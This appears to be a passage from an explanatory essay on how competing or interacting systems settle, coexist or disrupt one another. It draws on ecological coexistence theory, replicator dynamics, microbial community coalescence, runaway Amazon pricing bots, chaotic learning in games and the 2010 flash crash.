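Park's group also reported some jars in which both species survived, which they found hard to interpret. Edmunds, Cushing and colleagues (2003), in *Park's Tribolium Competition Experiments*, suggest that the joint system had three attractors. Two were states in which one species had excluded the other, and the third was a cycle in which both persisted, with their numbers alternating between two levels. If they are right, testing a few starting points could easily have missed one of these outcomes.

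### When niche differences are large enough

In Peter Chesson's coexistence theory, two competing species can coexist only if their niche difference is larger than their fitness difference. The niche difference measures how much more each species limits itself than it limits the other, for example because they eat different foods. The fitness difference is the gap in their overall competitive ability.

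For the Lotka–Volterra equations, both quantities have simple formulas. The overlap between the niches is

ρ = √(a₁₂a₂₁)

and the ratio of competitive abilities is

κ₁/κ₂ = (K₁/K₂)√(a₂₁/a₁₂)

The species coexist if the ratio of their abilities lies between ρ, the overlap, and 1/ρ. With coefficients of 0.5 and 0.6, the overlap is 0.55, and the species coexist because their ratio of 1.37 lies between 0.55 and 1.83. If a₂₁ rises to 1.2, the overlap becomes 0.77 and the range shrinks to between 0.77 and 1.29, while the ratio rises to 1.94, so species 1 takes over. When the overlap is exactly 1, both species can persist only if their abilities are exactly equal, and even then nothing would restore their numbers after a disturbance. When the overlap is above 1, each species hinders the other more than itself, and coexistence is impossible.

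*Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* distinguishes two kinds of mechanisms that help species coexist. Stabilizing mechanisms reduce niche overlap, for example when each species has its own best food. Equalizing mechanisms reduce differences in competitive ability. *P. bursaria* and its yeast are an example of stabilization.

The rule also distinguishes two kinds of successful invasion. *Can competitive effects and responses of alien and native species predict invasion* explains that an alien species can establish itself either because its niche is very different from the native's or because it is a much better competitor. If the niches differ enough, both species survive, but an alien that succeeds only because it competes better replaces the native. An observer who sees the alien spreading can't yet tell which is happening.

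*An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction* tested coexistence theory on a fruit fly, *Drosophila pallidifrons*, that faced both rising temperatures and competition. The theory's estimate of when the fly would die out was within about two generations of the observed date, even though the experiment broke many of the theory's assumptions, including that the environment stays constant. The theory also captured how temperature swings and competition had a smaller combined effect than their separate effects would suggest. However, the experiment left out migration and additional species, which would make forecasting harder outside a laboratory.

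Field evidence is harder to interpret. *Guild Structure in Coral Reef Fishes* examined which species occur together on reefs and did not find the pattern that competitive exclusion predicts. Under Chesson's theory, the species may coexist because they have different niches or because conditions change often enough to favor each in turn. But records of which species are present can't show whether either explanation is correct.

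Whether two species can coexist can depend heavily on the other species around them. *Emergent coexistence in multispecies microbial communities* reports hundreds of contests between pairs of bacteria taken from 12 stable communities. The bacteria in each pair had been living together, but when they were grown without the rest of the community, one usually excluded the other. A forecast based only on pairs would have wrongly predicted that many of these species could not live together.

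### Hawks and doves

The same four outcomes are possible when the competitors are two kinds of behavior within one species. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought game theory into biology in the 1970s with contests such as the hawk–dove game. Two animals compete for a prize worth 2 extra offspring. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury means 6 fewer offspring. A dove only threatens, and it retreats if the other animal attacks.

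Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 6, an average of −2. Two doves share the prize, for an average of 1 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes everything. The payoffs to the animal on the left are:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −2 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

No animal has to calculate anything, because animals with higher payoffs leave more offspring, who inherit their behavior. Replicator dynamics describes the result: the share of each strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. If p is the share of hawks, a hawk's average payoff is 2 − 4p and a dove's is 1 − p. The equation becomes

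dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 3p)

Hawks spread when they are less than a third of the population and decline when they are more, so any mixture of hawks and doves settles at one third hawks. At that point the animals average 2/3 per contest, less than the 1 they would get if all were doves. But a population of doves can't last once a hawk appears, because the first hawk gets 2 from every contest.

Maynard Smith and Price also asked whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that rare mutants cannot displace it once nearly everyone uses it. For a strategy S to be stable against a mutant T, S must either do better against S than T does, or do equally well against S and better against T than T does against itself. In this game, the stable strategy is to play hawk one third of the time. Every mutant ties with it in the first comparison, since hawks and doves both average 2/3 against it. In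 the second comparison, the stable strategy beats a mutant that plays hawk with probability q by 3(q − 1/3)², which is positive for every q except 1/3.

Changing the payoffs is enough to produce the other outcomes. If an injury subtracts 1 from an animal's payoff instead of 6, two hawks average 0.5 each, so being a hawk gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, and hawks take over. This is the same Prisoner's Dilemma that the two tenants faced with their thermostats. If the strategies are driving on the left and driving on the right, whichever is common enough at the start takes over. With three strategies, their shares of the population can also rise and fall in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

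The resemblance to competing species is exact. The mathematician Josef Hofbauer proved that replicator dynamics with n strategies is equivalent to a Lotka–Volterra system with n − 1 species. For hawks and doves, this means a single population. Let y be the number of hawks per dove, p/(1 − p). The equation above then becomes

dy/dt = y(1 − 2y)/(1 + y)

Dividing by 1 + y changes how fast y approaches its limit but not the limit itself. Without that factor, the equation is ordinary logistic growth with r = 1 and a carrying capacity of one half, or one hawk for every two doves. In the same way, two competing species correspond to a game with three strategies. So a result about which species survive is also a result about which strategies survive, provided that a strategy's growth depends on its payoff in this way.

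### Whole communities that meet

A settled community of species is itself a system that returns to its own state, and two such communities can mix, which ecologists call community coalescence. Floods mix soil microbes with river microbes, and a fecal transplant puts one person's gut microbes into another's gut. The mixture could consist of the best individual species from both sides, or one community could survive more or less intact.

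In *Community-level cohesion without cooperation*, Tikhonov (2015) showed that a community can win as a unit even if its members only compete with each other. The model has several kinds of food, and each species can eat some of them. All individuals that can eat a given food share it equally, and a species grows if its members get more than they need to maintain themselves. No species feeds on another's waste or directly helps another.

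An invented example shows how the members' fates become linked. Foods A and B each supply 100 units. One community consists of a single generalist that eats both foods and needs 1.9 units per individual. Its population settles at about 105, where each individual gets 0.95 units of each food. The other community has a specialist on A that needs 0.8 units per individual and a specialist on B that needs 1.05.

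If the B specialist arrives alone, it fails, because food B yields only 0.95. The A specialist succeeds and drives the yield from A down to 0.8. The generalist then declines to about 91, and the yield from B rises to 1.1. The B specialist can now establish itself. It pushes the yield from B down to 1.05, which leaves the generalist with 1.85 in total, less than the 1.9 it needs, and the generalist dies out. The B specialist survives only because the A specialist weakened their common competitor, an effect Tikhonov sums up with the saying "enemy of my enemy is my friend".

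In this model one number, which Tikhonov calls F, always rises as a community settles, and a merged community settles where F is highest for the species available. For a settled community it has a simple meaning:

F = −Σ(Rᵢ/R) ln Hᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the supply of food i, R is the total supply, and Hᵢ is the amount of food i each eater gets relative to the average cost of being able to eat one food. A community therefore has a high F if it leaves little food per head for outsiders, much as in the R* rule. If that average cost is 1 in the example, the generalist has an F of 0.05 and the two specialists together have an F of 0.09.

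Tikhonov then tested whether a community's F or the individual quality of its members better predicts which species survive. From 50 random species, he built 70,160 stable communities of four. He then ran 500 contests between communities with a high F but individually poor members and communities with a low F but individually good ones. Most of the species that died out came from the low-F communities. A community's F, measured in isolation, therefore predicted survival well, unlike the individual performance of its species.

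The effect depends on the species being nearly equal in efficiency. When Tikhonov made their costs vary a hundred times more, good communities were those made up of good species. He also warns that F exists only because the model is so convenient, and that collective dynamics "are almost never reducible to solving an optimization problem", so real communities may have no single number to compare.

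### Mixing experiments with microbes

Sierocinski, Milferstedt and colleagues (2017), in *A single community dominates structure and function of a mixture*, tested a version of this prediction with microbes that turn organic waste into methane. They took methane output as a sign of how fully a community used its food. When they mixed two communities, methane output was intermediate at first. After five weeks it matched that of the more productive community, and the mix of species had also come to resemble that community's. A mixture of ten communities likewise produced as much methane as the most productive one did alone, and its composition most closely resembled that community's.

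No single community took over completely. The best community contributed an estimated 40% of its taxa (kinds of microbe) to the ten-way mixture, and only two others contributed more than 10% of theirs. If each kind of microbe had succeeded independently of the others, the more productive communities should generally have contributed more. Sierocinski and colleagues found no such pattern among the ten and concluded that groups of microbes probably survived together. This evidence is indirect because many of the microbes are too hard to grow alone to test the idea directly.

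*Interspecies Interactions Drive Community-Level Selection in Microbial Coalescence* (Song, Hu and Gore, 2026) describes a larger experiment that shows how often one community takes over. The researchers assembled 30 communities from 54 strains of bacteria, let each settle for a week, and mixed them in pairs. Of 83 mixtures, 54 came to resemble one parent and not the other, 3 became balanced blends of both, and 26 settled into a composition unlike either. That last outcome is close to an emergent target, but the researchers did not disturb these mixtures to see whether they would return to the same composition.

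The researchers then repeated the mixings with less food and with more. More food makes bacteria change their surroundings faster, so each species affects the others more strongly. To measure this effect, they introduced small numbers of one species into a culture of another and counted how often the newcomer failed to establish itself. The last row in the table shows how well a contest between the two communities' most common species predicted which community would prevail, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

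| | Poor medium | Standard medium | Rich medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers that failed | 2% | 33% | 48% |
| One community took over | 39% | 65% | 76% |
| Balanced blend | 53% | 4% | 6% |
| New composition | 8% | 31% | 18% |
| Predictive power of the top species (R²) | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.49 |

Communities grown from soil and compost samples followed a similar trend, with one community taking over in 37%, 70% and 77% of cases.

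Song and colleagues explain this with a Lotka–Volterra model whose competition coefficients are random. While a community is settling, species that compete strongly with each other eliminate one another, so the survivors compete relatively weakly among themselves. They compete more strongly with outsiders, which have not gone through this process with them. When two such communities meet, the members of each therefore tend to survive or die out together. At an intermediate strength of competition, one community took over in 61% of simulated mixtures, close to the 65% in the standard medium, even though the model's species had not evolved together.

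A community can also protect a member that would do badly alone. *Strain displacement in microbiomes via ecological competition* describes invading strains of *E. coli* that always established themselves against a lone resident strain of the same species but always failed when the resident lived among 15 species of human gut bacteria.

### Predicting which community wins

In the rich medium, the most common species often decided the outcome by changing the acidity, so knowing that species and the pH helped predict the winner. When an acidic community met an alkaline one, the acidic community won 91% of the time, compared with 56% in the standard medium. One community still usually took over in the standard medium, but the result of competition between the top species did little to predict which one.

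The type of food can make a similar difference. Diaz-Colunga, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Top-down and bottom-up cohesiveness in microbial community coalescence*, collected microbes from eight soil and plant samples and grew them on either citrate or glutamine. They isolated the most common species in each community, made these species compete in pairs, and then mixed the whole communities. The contest between the two most common species predicted much of the result of mixing their communities on citrate (R² = 0.57), but little of it on glutamine (R² = 0.15).

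They attribute this to who feeds whom. If the top species lives on the supplied food and the rarer species live on its waste, they succeed or fail with it. But sometimes the top species also feeds on the rarer species' waste. In their simulations, many top species that could barely invade a community alone, or could not invade at all, became common when they arrived with their usual partners. In the experiments, this kind of help appeared more often on glutamine. When the researchers excluded the cases where it was strong, the contest between top species predicted the outcome about equally well on both foods.

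Diaz-Colunga and colleagues also checked a simpler explanation, that some samples just contained fitter microbes. They found no correlation between how fast a community's top species grew alone and how fast its rarer species did, and several of the rarer species could not grow alone.

When two communities mix, their environment sometimes affects the outcome more than either community does. *Bacterial community adaptation after brackish and freshwater coalescence* describes mixtures of river and estuary bacteria in five ratios. In fresh water, the mixtures came to resemble the freshwater community even when they started with little of it. In brackish water, the local community also had the advantage, but the starting ratio mattered more. Soil experiments in *Interplay of ecological processes modulates microbial community reassembly following coalescence* showed a similar home advantage in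 some mixtures, where physical and chemical conditions accounted for over 90% of the differences in composition. In other mixtures, these conditions accounted for less than 40%, and interactions between species mattered more.

Tikhonov's model rules out any lasting effect of the mixing ratio, while Lotka and Volterra's equations allow one when species strongly hinder each other. Goldman, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Competition for shared resources increases dependence on initial population size during coalescence* by mixing eight pairs of gut communities in ratios that varied a millionfold. Goldman (2023) reports in a thesis on such mixtures, *Propagule size has context-dependent effects on colonization success*, that the overall composition mostly stayed the same across ratios, but the success of certain bacteria depended on their starting numbers.

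An early advantage does not always lead to domination. In *Community coalescence reveals strong selection and coexistence within species*, a preprint from November 2025, researchers mixed gut microbial communities from different people and tracked strains of the same species. In most pairs, one strain had a strong advantage at first. In many species, that advantage shrank as the strains interacted with the rest of the community, and both strains persisted for a long time. In others, one strain eliminated the other.

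## Mutual disruption: runaway loops, cycles and chaos

Competing populations usually settle, even if only one survives. Other pairs of systems never settle, because each keeps reacting to the other in ways that prevent both from reaching their targets. This disruption takes three forms. In a runaway, some quantity grows until something outside the two systems stops it. In a cycle, the joint system keeps passing through the same states, so anyone who has watched one round can forecast the next. In chaotic motion, the system stays within bounds but never repeats, and a tiny error in measuring its current state grows until a detailed forecast is useless.

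### The $23 million book

The biologist Michael Eisen found a runaway price on Amazon when someone in his laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Eisen (2011) reports in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that used copies started at $35.54 and the two new copies at $1,730,045.91.

The sellers of the new copies were profnath and bordeebook. According to Eisen's post, as quoted by Adweek, profnath set its price once a day to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each daily round therefore multiplied both prices by 1.268, a rise of about 27%. When profnath was asking $1.73 million, bordeebook's rule gave about $2.2 million, and ten more rounds would bring that to $23.7 million. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April 2011.

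Each rule made sense by itself. Eisen guessed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition (recounted in Druett, 2011). He thought that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so its price had to cover that purchase. But no pair of positive prices satisfies both rules, because profnath's price must be 99.8% of bordeebook's, while bordeebook's must be about 127% of profnath's.

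Two rules like these keep prices stable only if their multipliers have a product of exactly 1. With profnath's discount, any markup above about 0.17% makes prices climb, and any smaller one makes them fall towards zero. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a newspaper report that sellers could set their prices to stay $1 below a rival's. If two sellers do that to each other, prices also fall, by $1 at each adjustment, until they reach a floor.

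Neither program had an upper limit, so someone at profnath had to step in and cut the price to $106.23. Bordeebook's rule was still running and automatically set its price to $134.97, according to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*. If profnath had switched its rule back on, the price would have passed $23 million again in about seven weeks.

Two opposed thermostats can also escalate, but their heating and cooling cancel out. The booksellers' adjustments compounded, so the price kept rising. Their programs weren't learning, unlike pricing programs that learn to keep prices high together.

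### Two learners and one product

Learning doesn't prevent a runaway. Suppose one learner controls x and tries to lower the product xy, while another controls y and tries to raise it. The only Nash equilibrium is at x = 0 and y = 0. If each learner moves along its own slope, and both move at the same moment with step size s, their new positions are

x′ = x − sy

y′ = y + sx

Squaring and adding these gives

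x′² + y′² = (1 + s²)(x² + y²)

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + s²). With s = 0.1, the pair goes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), then to (0.99, 0.2), and circles the equilibrium about once every 63 steps. The distance grows by about half a percent per step, so after 100 steps it is 1.64 times its starting value.

Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. With s = 0.01, the pair takes 1,000 steps to turn through about the same angle, and the distance grows by 5%. If the steps keep shrinking fast enough, the pair ends up on a circle whose size depends on where it started (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020, *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*).

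If the learners take turns, so that y responds to the new x, they circle forever at a nearly constant distance. In the extra-gradient method, each learner works out where both would be after one step, then moves from its current position using the slope at that predicted point. This makes the pair spiral inwards. With s = 0.1, the distance falls to about 61% of its original value in 100 steps.

The learners' goals are the same in all these versions, so knowing the goals isn't enough to predict whether the pair runs away, cycles or settles. In *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025) found similar differences between three step-by-step models of learning and evolution. All three approach replicator dynamics as their steps shrink, but with larger steps they can behave very differently, even when each player has only two strategies.

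### Rock, paper, scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of endless cycling. Let R, P and S be the shares of a population that play each move, with a win worth 1 and a loss costing 1. Under replicator dynamics,

dR/dt = R(S − P)

dP/dt = P(R − S)

dS/dt = S(P − R)

The three growth rates add up to zero, so the product of the population shares, R × P × S, never changes. If half the population starts out playing rock and a quarter plays each of the others, the product is 1/32. At equal thirds it would be 1/27, so the population can never reach equal thirds and circles around that point. A disturbance moves the population onto a different loop, where it stays, so none of these loops is an attractor.

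If the reward for a win is larger than the penalty for a loss, the population spirals in to equal thirds of rock, paper and scissors. If the penalty is larger, the swings get wider, and in a finite population one type eventually dies out. The type it used to beat then wins. For example, if scissors dies out, paper wins because nothing is left that beats it.

Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported a natural cycle in 1996, among male side-blotched lizards in California. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones. Yellow-throated males resemble females and sneak matings in the orange males' large territories. Blue-throated males guard their mates closely enough to keep the yellow males away. Over several years, each colour became common in turn.

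In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues set up the same relationship with three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One strain makes a toxin that kills the second, and the third is resistant to it. The sensitive cells outgrow the resistant ones, because resistance slows growth. The resistant cells outgrow the toxin-makers, because making the toxin slows growth even more. In a well-mixed flask, the sensitive strain died out and the resistant strain then took over, as the rule about the extinct type predicts. On a solid surface, where cells compete mainly with their neighbours, all three survived in patches that kept invading one another. When the researchers mixed up the patches each time they moved the bacteria to a fresh surface, diversity collapsed again.

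On the plate's surface, no strain could keep the territory it took, but every strain persisted. This is disruption if an observer watches one spot and coexistence if they watch the whole plate. Similar cycles of winners occur among competing programs in the computer game Core War.

Reasoning about what others think may sustain cycles, although economists have argued that it will speed up convergence to a Nash equilibrium. Frey and Goldstone (2013), in *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, tested this with a group game that rewards players for thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. The groups cycled steadily, which Frey and Goldstone attribute to this kind of reasoning. Players reasoned roughly two steps ahead and added about half a step with each session.

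Cycling can even give both players higher scores than equilibrium. In a game based on one that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1964, two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. The follower scores a point if the numbers match. The leader scores a point if its number is one higher than the follower's, with 1 counting as one higher than 3. If neither happens, both lose a point. At the Nash equilibrium, both choose at random and average zero. Suppose instead that they start at (1, 1), with the follower's number listed first, and take turns switching to a better reply. They then go through (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 1) before returning to (1, 1). One of them scores at every stage, and they never reach the outcomes where both lose a point.

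### Learning that becomes chaotic

In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) showed that two players learning rock-paper-scissors can become unpredictable. In their simulation, each player's mix of moves changes by replicator dynamics. They changed one rule, so that a tie adds ε to one player's score and subtracts ε from the other's. Their example is two broadcasters choosing sports, news or drama for the same time slot, where one has better programmes in every category.

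When ε was zero, the learning followed regular paths. For five starting points, the researchers measured how quickly nearby paths separate. Three of the five led to chaos at ε = 0.25, and four did at ε = 0.5. In the fastest case, a small difference in starting strategies grows tenfold about every 37 units of time, so measuring the strategies ten times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about 37 units. Regular paths also run arbitrarily close to chaotic ones, so an observer who knows the starting point only roughly can't tell which kind of path to expect.

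Each player's average payoff was the same as at the Nash equilibrium, although it varied more from moment to moment. Sato and colleagues think chaos may prevent clever players from exploiting each other. If one player's learning follows a regular pattern, even a crude forecaster can take advantage of it. Sato and colleagues conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at a Nash equilibrium or in chaos, because in both cases neither can do better by predicting the other. If this is right, making both systems smarter won't necessarily make the pair easier to predict.

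To find out how common such behaviour is, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated random games in which two players had 50 moves each. The players kept a score Q for every move and updated it by the rule

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + latest average payoff

They then chose each move with probability proportional to e^(βQ). A larger α makes them forget faster, and a larger β makes them respond more strongly to differences in score.

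Learning tended to settle when the game was nearly zero-sum and memories were short, and to cycle or become chaotic when the players' payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. In the most complicated case shown, a move could be very likely in short bursts and have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² in between. For games with very many moves, whether learning settles depends on how closely the players' payoffs are related and on the ratio α/β. Someone who knows both can therefore make a good guess about the kind of behaviour without simulating the game.

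Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculated that in random games with many moves, the range of conditions under which learning settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. Real games aren't random, though, and some have a structure that helps learning settle. The survey *Preference graphs* (2025) lists several kinds in which replicator dynamics converges to an equilibrium. One is the potential game, in which a single quantity rises whenever any player improves its own payoff.

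### Averages that remain predictable

The players' average strategies may be predictable even when their strategies at a particular moment are not. Suppose many drivers choose between two roads every day. If a share x of them takes the first road, the trip takes 70x minutes on the first road and 30(1 − x) minutes on the other. At equilibrium, x is 0.3 and both trips take 21 minutes.

The drivers adjust by multiplicative weights, a common learning rule. Each day, the ratio of drivers on the first road to drivers on the second changes by a factor of

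e^(−η(100x − 30))

Here η is the learning rate, and the expression in the inner brackets is the difference between the two travel times. If η is below about 0.095, the traffic settles at the equilibrium. At 0.11, the drivers overreact, and x ends up alternating between about 0.5 and 0.1. Much higher rates produce chaos.

The average of x is 0.3 in all these cases. The logarithm of the ratio changes each day by an amount proportional to 0.3 − x, and since the logarithm stays within bounds, those changes must average to zero. But the average trip is longer when the traffic swings. It takes 21 minutes plus 100 times the variance of x, or 25 minutes when x alternates between 0.5 and 0.1.

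*Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to chaotic learning in games with two roads. A chaotic system can still visit each part of its range with a steady long-run frequency. Those frequencies give the long-run averages of payoffs, total costs and regret, which is how much better a player would have done by sticking to its best single strategy. In some settings, though, the system has more than one set of frequencies, and the starting point determines which applies.

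Something similar happens in two-player zero-sum games. If the learners' average regret shrinks to zero, the average of their play over time can approach a Nash equilibrium even while the play itself keeps orbiting (*Disc Game Dynamics*, 2025).

### Attractors with no solution inside

The xy game is fragile, because the slightest change can turn its endless family of circles into a single stable loop. Hsieh and colleagues add a small term to the quantity that the two learners fight over:

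xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

The origin is still the only point where both learners' slopes are zero. But the new term pushes the pair outwards near the origin and inwards far from it. For small ε, the pushes balance near a circle of radius √(4/3), or about 1.15, and the pair circles there indefinitely. The extra-gradient method solves the plain xy game, but here it gets stuck on the loop like the other methods. Averaging its positions over time doesn't fix this in general, since Hsieh and colleagues also show that averages can converge to points that aren't solutions.

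They prove that, for a wide family of learning methods, learners can converge to any attractor of the continuous motion that their method approximates. If the learners start close enough to the attractor, and their steps are small and shrink at a suitable rate, they will converge to it with a probability as close to 1 as we like. The attractor doesn't have to contain a solution of the game, or even a point where both slopes are zero.

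In another of their examples, the game has a stable solution near (0.08, 0.4), but an unstable loop surrounds it. Learners that start outside this loop move away to a different, stable loop further out. A test that started learners only near the solution would overstate how often they reach it.

These examples have only two variables, and Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such loops trap large neural networks trained against each other. The stable loops resemble emergent targets, but the pair keeps moving around them and never comes to rest.

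### A game that defeats every smooth rule

Milionis and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem using a game in which each player has three strategies. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and an asterisk marks a Nash equilibrium.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1* | 0, −1 | −1, 1* |
| Centre | −1, 0 | 0, 0* | −1, 0* |
| Bottom | 1, −1* | 0, −1* | −2, −2 |

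Each marked cell shares a row or column with the next, and mixtures of two neighbouring equilibria are also equilibria. These mixtures form a closed loop with six sides.

The theorem covers any deterministic rule that moves the players continuously through the space of mixed strategies and keeps them at any equilibrium they reach. Such a rule counts as convergent only if some quantity falls along every path outside the equilibria and is constant across each connected group of equilibria. Milionis and colleagues prove that no rule converges in this sense in the game above. If one did, the whole strategy space would flow into a thin band around the loop, which is topologically impossible because the band has a hole in the middle and the space doesn't.

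Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the proof of this result needs both the demanding definition of convergence and a degenerate game, one with coincidences among its payoffs that almost no games have. In any non-degenerate game, a rule that moves straight toward one chosen equilibrium will work. But somebody has to find that equilibrium first, and no one knows a fast way to do that in general.

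Biggar and colleagues therefore suspect that the real obstacle is calculating which way to move. They conjecture that if some convergent rule were easy to compute at every point in every game, finding a Nash equilibrium would be easy too. Most computer scientists doubt that finding one is easy. Biggar's team proved statements of this kind for two families of rules, but the general conjecture is still open.

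Milionis and colleagues' result for approximate equilibria holds for a whole family of games around the one in the table, but it assumes that the rule leaves the players where they are at every approximate equilibrium. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, shows that with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the result holds even if players could still gain up to about 0.09 by switching strategies.

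Neither theorem applies to rules that use chance. Players who jump to random points will eventually get close to an equilibrium, though it may take a very long time. More encouragingly, *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that among many-player games that have an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, a single simple rule reaches such an equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction.

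### Predicting attractors instead

If learning often fails to reach an equilibrium, we could try to predict its attractors instead. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* starts from a 1978 theorem by the mathematician Charles Conley. A state is chain recurrent if the system can return to it by following its own motion with occasional nudges, however small we require the nudges to be. Conley proved that every system of this kind converges to its chain recurrent states, which include resting points, cycles and chaotic regions.

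That guarantee can be too weak to be useful. In the continuous version of the xy game, every state lies on a circle and is therefore chain recurrent, so the theorem does not rule out any state.

A more practical tool is the preference graph. It has a node for each combination of pure strategies, and an arrow from one node to another if a single player would gain by making that switch. A sink equilibrium is a set of nodes that no arrow leaves and in which every node can be reached from every other by following arrows. In the tenants' heating game, the only sink equilibrium is the node where both choose extreme settings. In the game of leaders and followers, it is the cycle of six outcomes.

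Earlier work proved that every attractor of replicator dynamics contains at least one sink equilibrium, so there can only be finitely many attractors. Researchers hoped that each attractor would match exactly one sink equilibrium, but Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disproved this, partly with a game that has two sink equilibria and only one attractor. The match can fail because each arrow describes one player switching while the others stay put, whereas learners all adjust at once. Two players who each make a safe move can together drift towards outcomes outside the sink equilibrium.

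*What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) shows when the graph is still enough to predict stability under a broad class of learning rules that includes replicator dynamics. The paper proves that if a set of mixed strategies is stable under these rules, no arrow leads out of the pure outcomes it contains. The converse holds when the set consists of every combination of some subset of each player's strategies, but not in general. In one three-player game from the paper, no arrow leaves a set, but learners that start nearby drift away from it.

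In such cases, the size of the payoffs matters as well as their order, and Abbadi and colleagues give a condition on the payoffs that guarantees stability. They note that when designers use numerical rewards to express a ranking of outcomes, two sets of rewards with the same ranking can lead learners to behave very differently.

Cycles are easier to analyze. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026), a sink equilibrium that is a simple cycle is an attractor of replicator dynamics, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. We can therefore predict from the arrows alone that followers and leaders who start near their six-step cycle will approach it. The paper also provides a fast stability test for other repeating sequences, but someone must first propose the sequence.

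### Trading programs and Wikipedia bots

Outside mathematics, it can be hard to establish whether programs have disrupted each other. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within minutes. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points.

US market regulators published their explanation that September. A large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and then rapidly traded them back and forth. This raised the trading volume without bringing in new buyers, so the investor's program sold faster. The futures price began to recover after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds.

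The exchange's operator disputed this account, objecting that the investor's sales were legitimate and made up only a small share of trading. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, who studied records of individual accounts, concluded that high-frequency traders hadn't started the crash but had made it worse. In 2015, US authorities accused a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to it with large sell orders that he never meant to complete. He later pleaded guilty to that kind of deception, but how much his orders contributed to the crash remains in dispute. The feedback between volume and selling could have amplified a fall whatever started it, but its share of the damage is also hard to measure. The book-price spiral is a much clearer case because Eisen could recover both rules from the prices alone.

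In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues examined ten years of edits by Wikipedia bots, programs that carry out routine maintenance. Their evidence of conflict was a count of reverts, edits that undo earlier ones. Bots repeatedly undid each other's work, sometimes over several years, and the researchers interpreted much of this as conflict.

Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker then reanalysed the reverts by looking at what the bots were doing, and found that most weren't conflict. Some came from bots that keep redirects up to date. If an editor renames an article, a bot changes old links to point to the new title. If someone later restores the old title, another bot changes the links back. That counts as a revert because it undoes the first bot's edit, but both bots have the same goal and are responding to changes that people made.

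Switching one bot off would distinguish the two cases. In a real fight, the page would settle on the version the remaining bot favours. With the redirects, the remaining bot would keep making the updates that both bots had made before.

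## Which goals survive selection

When systems in a population collide repeatedly, the successful ones tend to multiply, because people copy them or because they leave more offspring. One might expect that eventually only systems that aim directly at what makes them succeed will remain. In the early 1950s the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman used a similar argument to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. On their account, firms that pursue anything else earn less and go out of business, so the survivors behave like profit maximizers even if none of them is trying to be one.

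In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach, which gives economists a way to test this expectation. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) describes its three steps: preferences guide behaviour, behaviour determines payoffs, and payoffs determine which preferences spread. The hawks and doves in the earlier example inherit a way of behaving, but individuals in this approach inherit a goal and choose whatever behaviour serves it against the opponent they meet. We can then ask whether selection aligns that goal with the payoff.

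### A firm that likes to sell

Suppose two firms sell the same product, have no costs, and face a price of 12 minus their total output. If they produce x₁ and x₂, firm 1 earns x₁(12 − x₁ − x₂). Its most profitable output is (12 − x₂)/2, and firm 2's is (12 − x₁)/2. Both firms produce their most profitable output only when each produces 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

Now suppose firm 1 hires a manager who likes selling for its own sake and acts as if every unit brought in 3 more than it does. Firm 1's output rule becomes (15 − x₂)/2. Firm 2 still cares only about profit, but it knows about the bias and plans for it. Firm 1 then produces 6 units and firm 2 produces 3, at a price of 3, so firm 1 earns 18 and firm 2 earns 9.

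Firm 1 makes more profit because it cares about something besides profit. This bias convinces firm 2 that firm 1 will produce 6, so firm 2 produces only 3. Against an output of 3, firm 1 would earn the most, 20.25, by producing 4.5. But if firm 1 wanted only profit, firm 2 would expect it to produce less than 6, and would itself produce more than 3.

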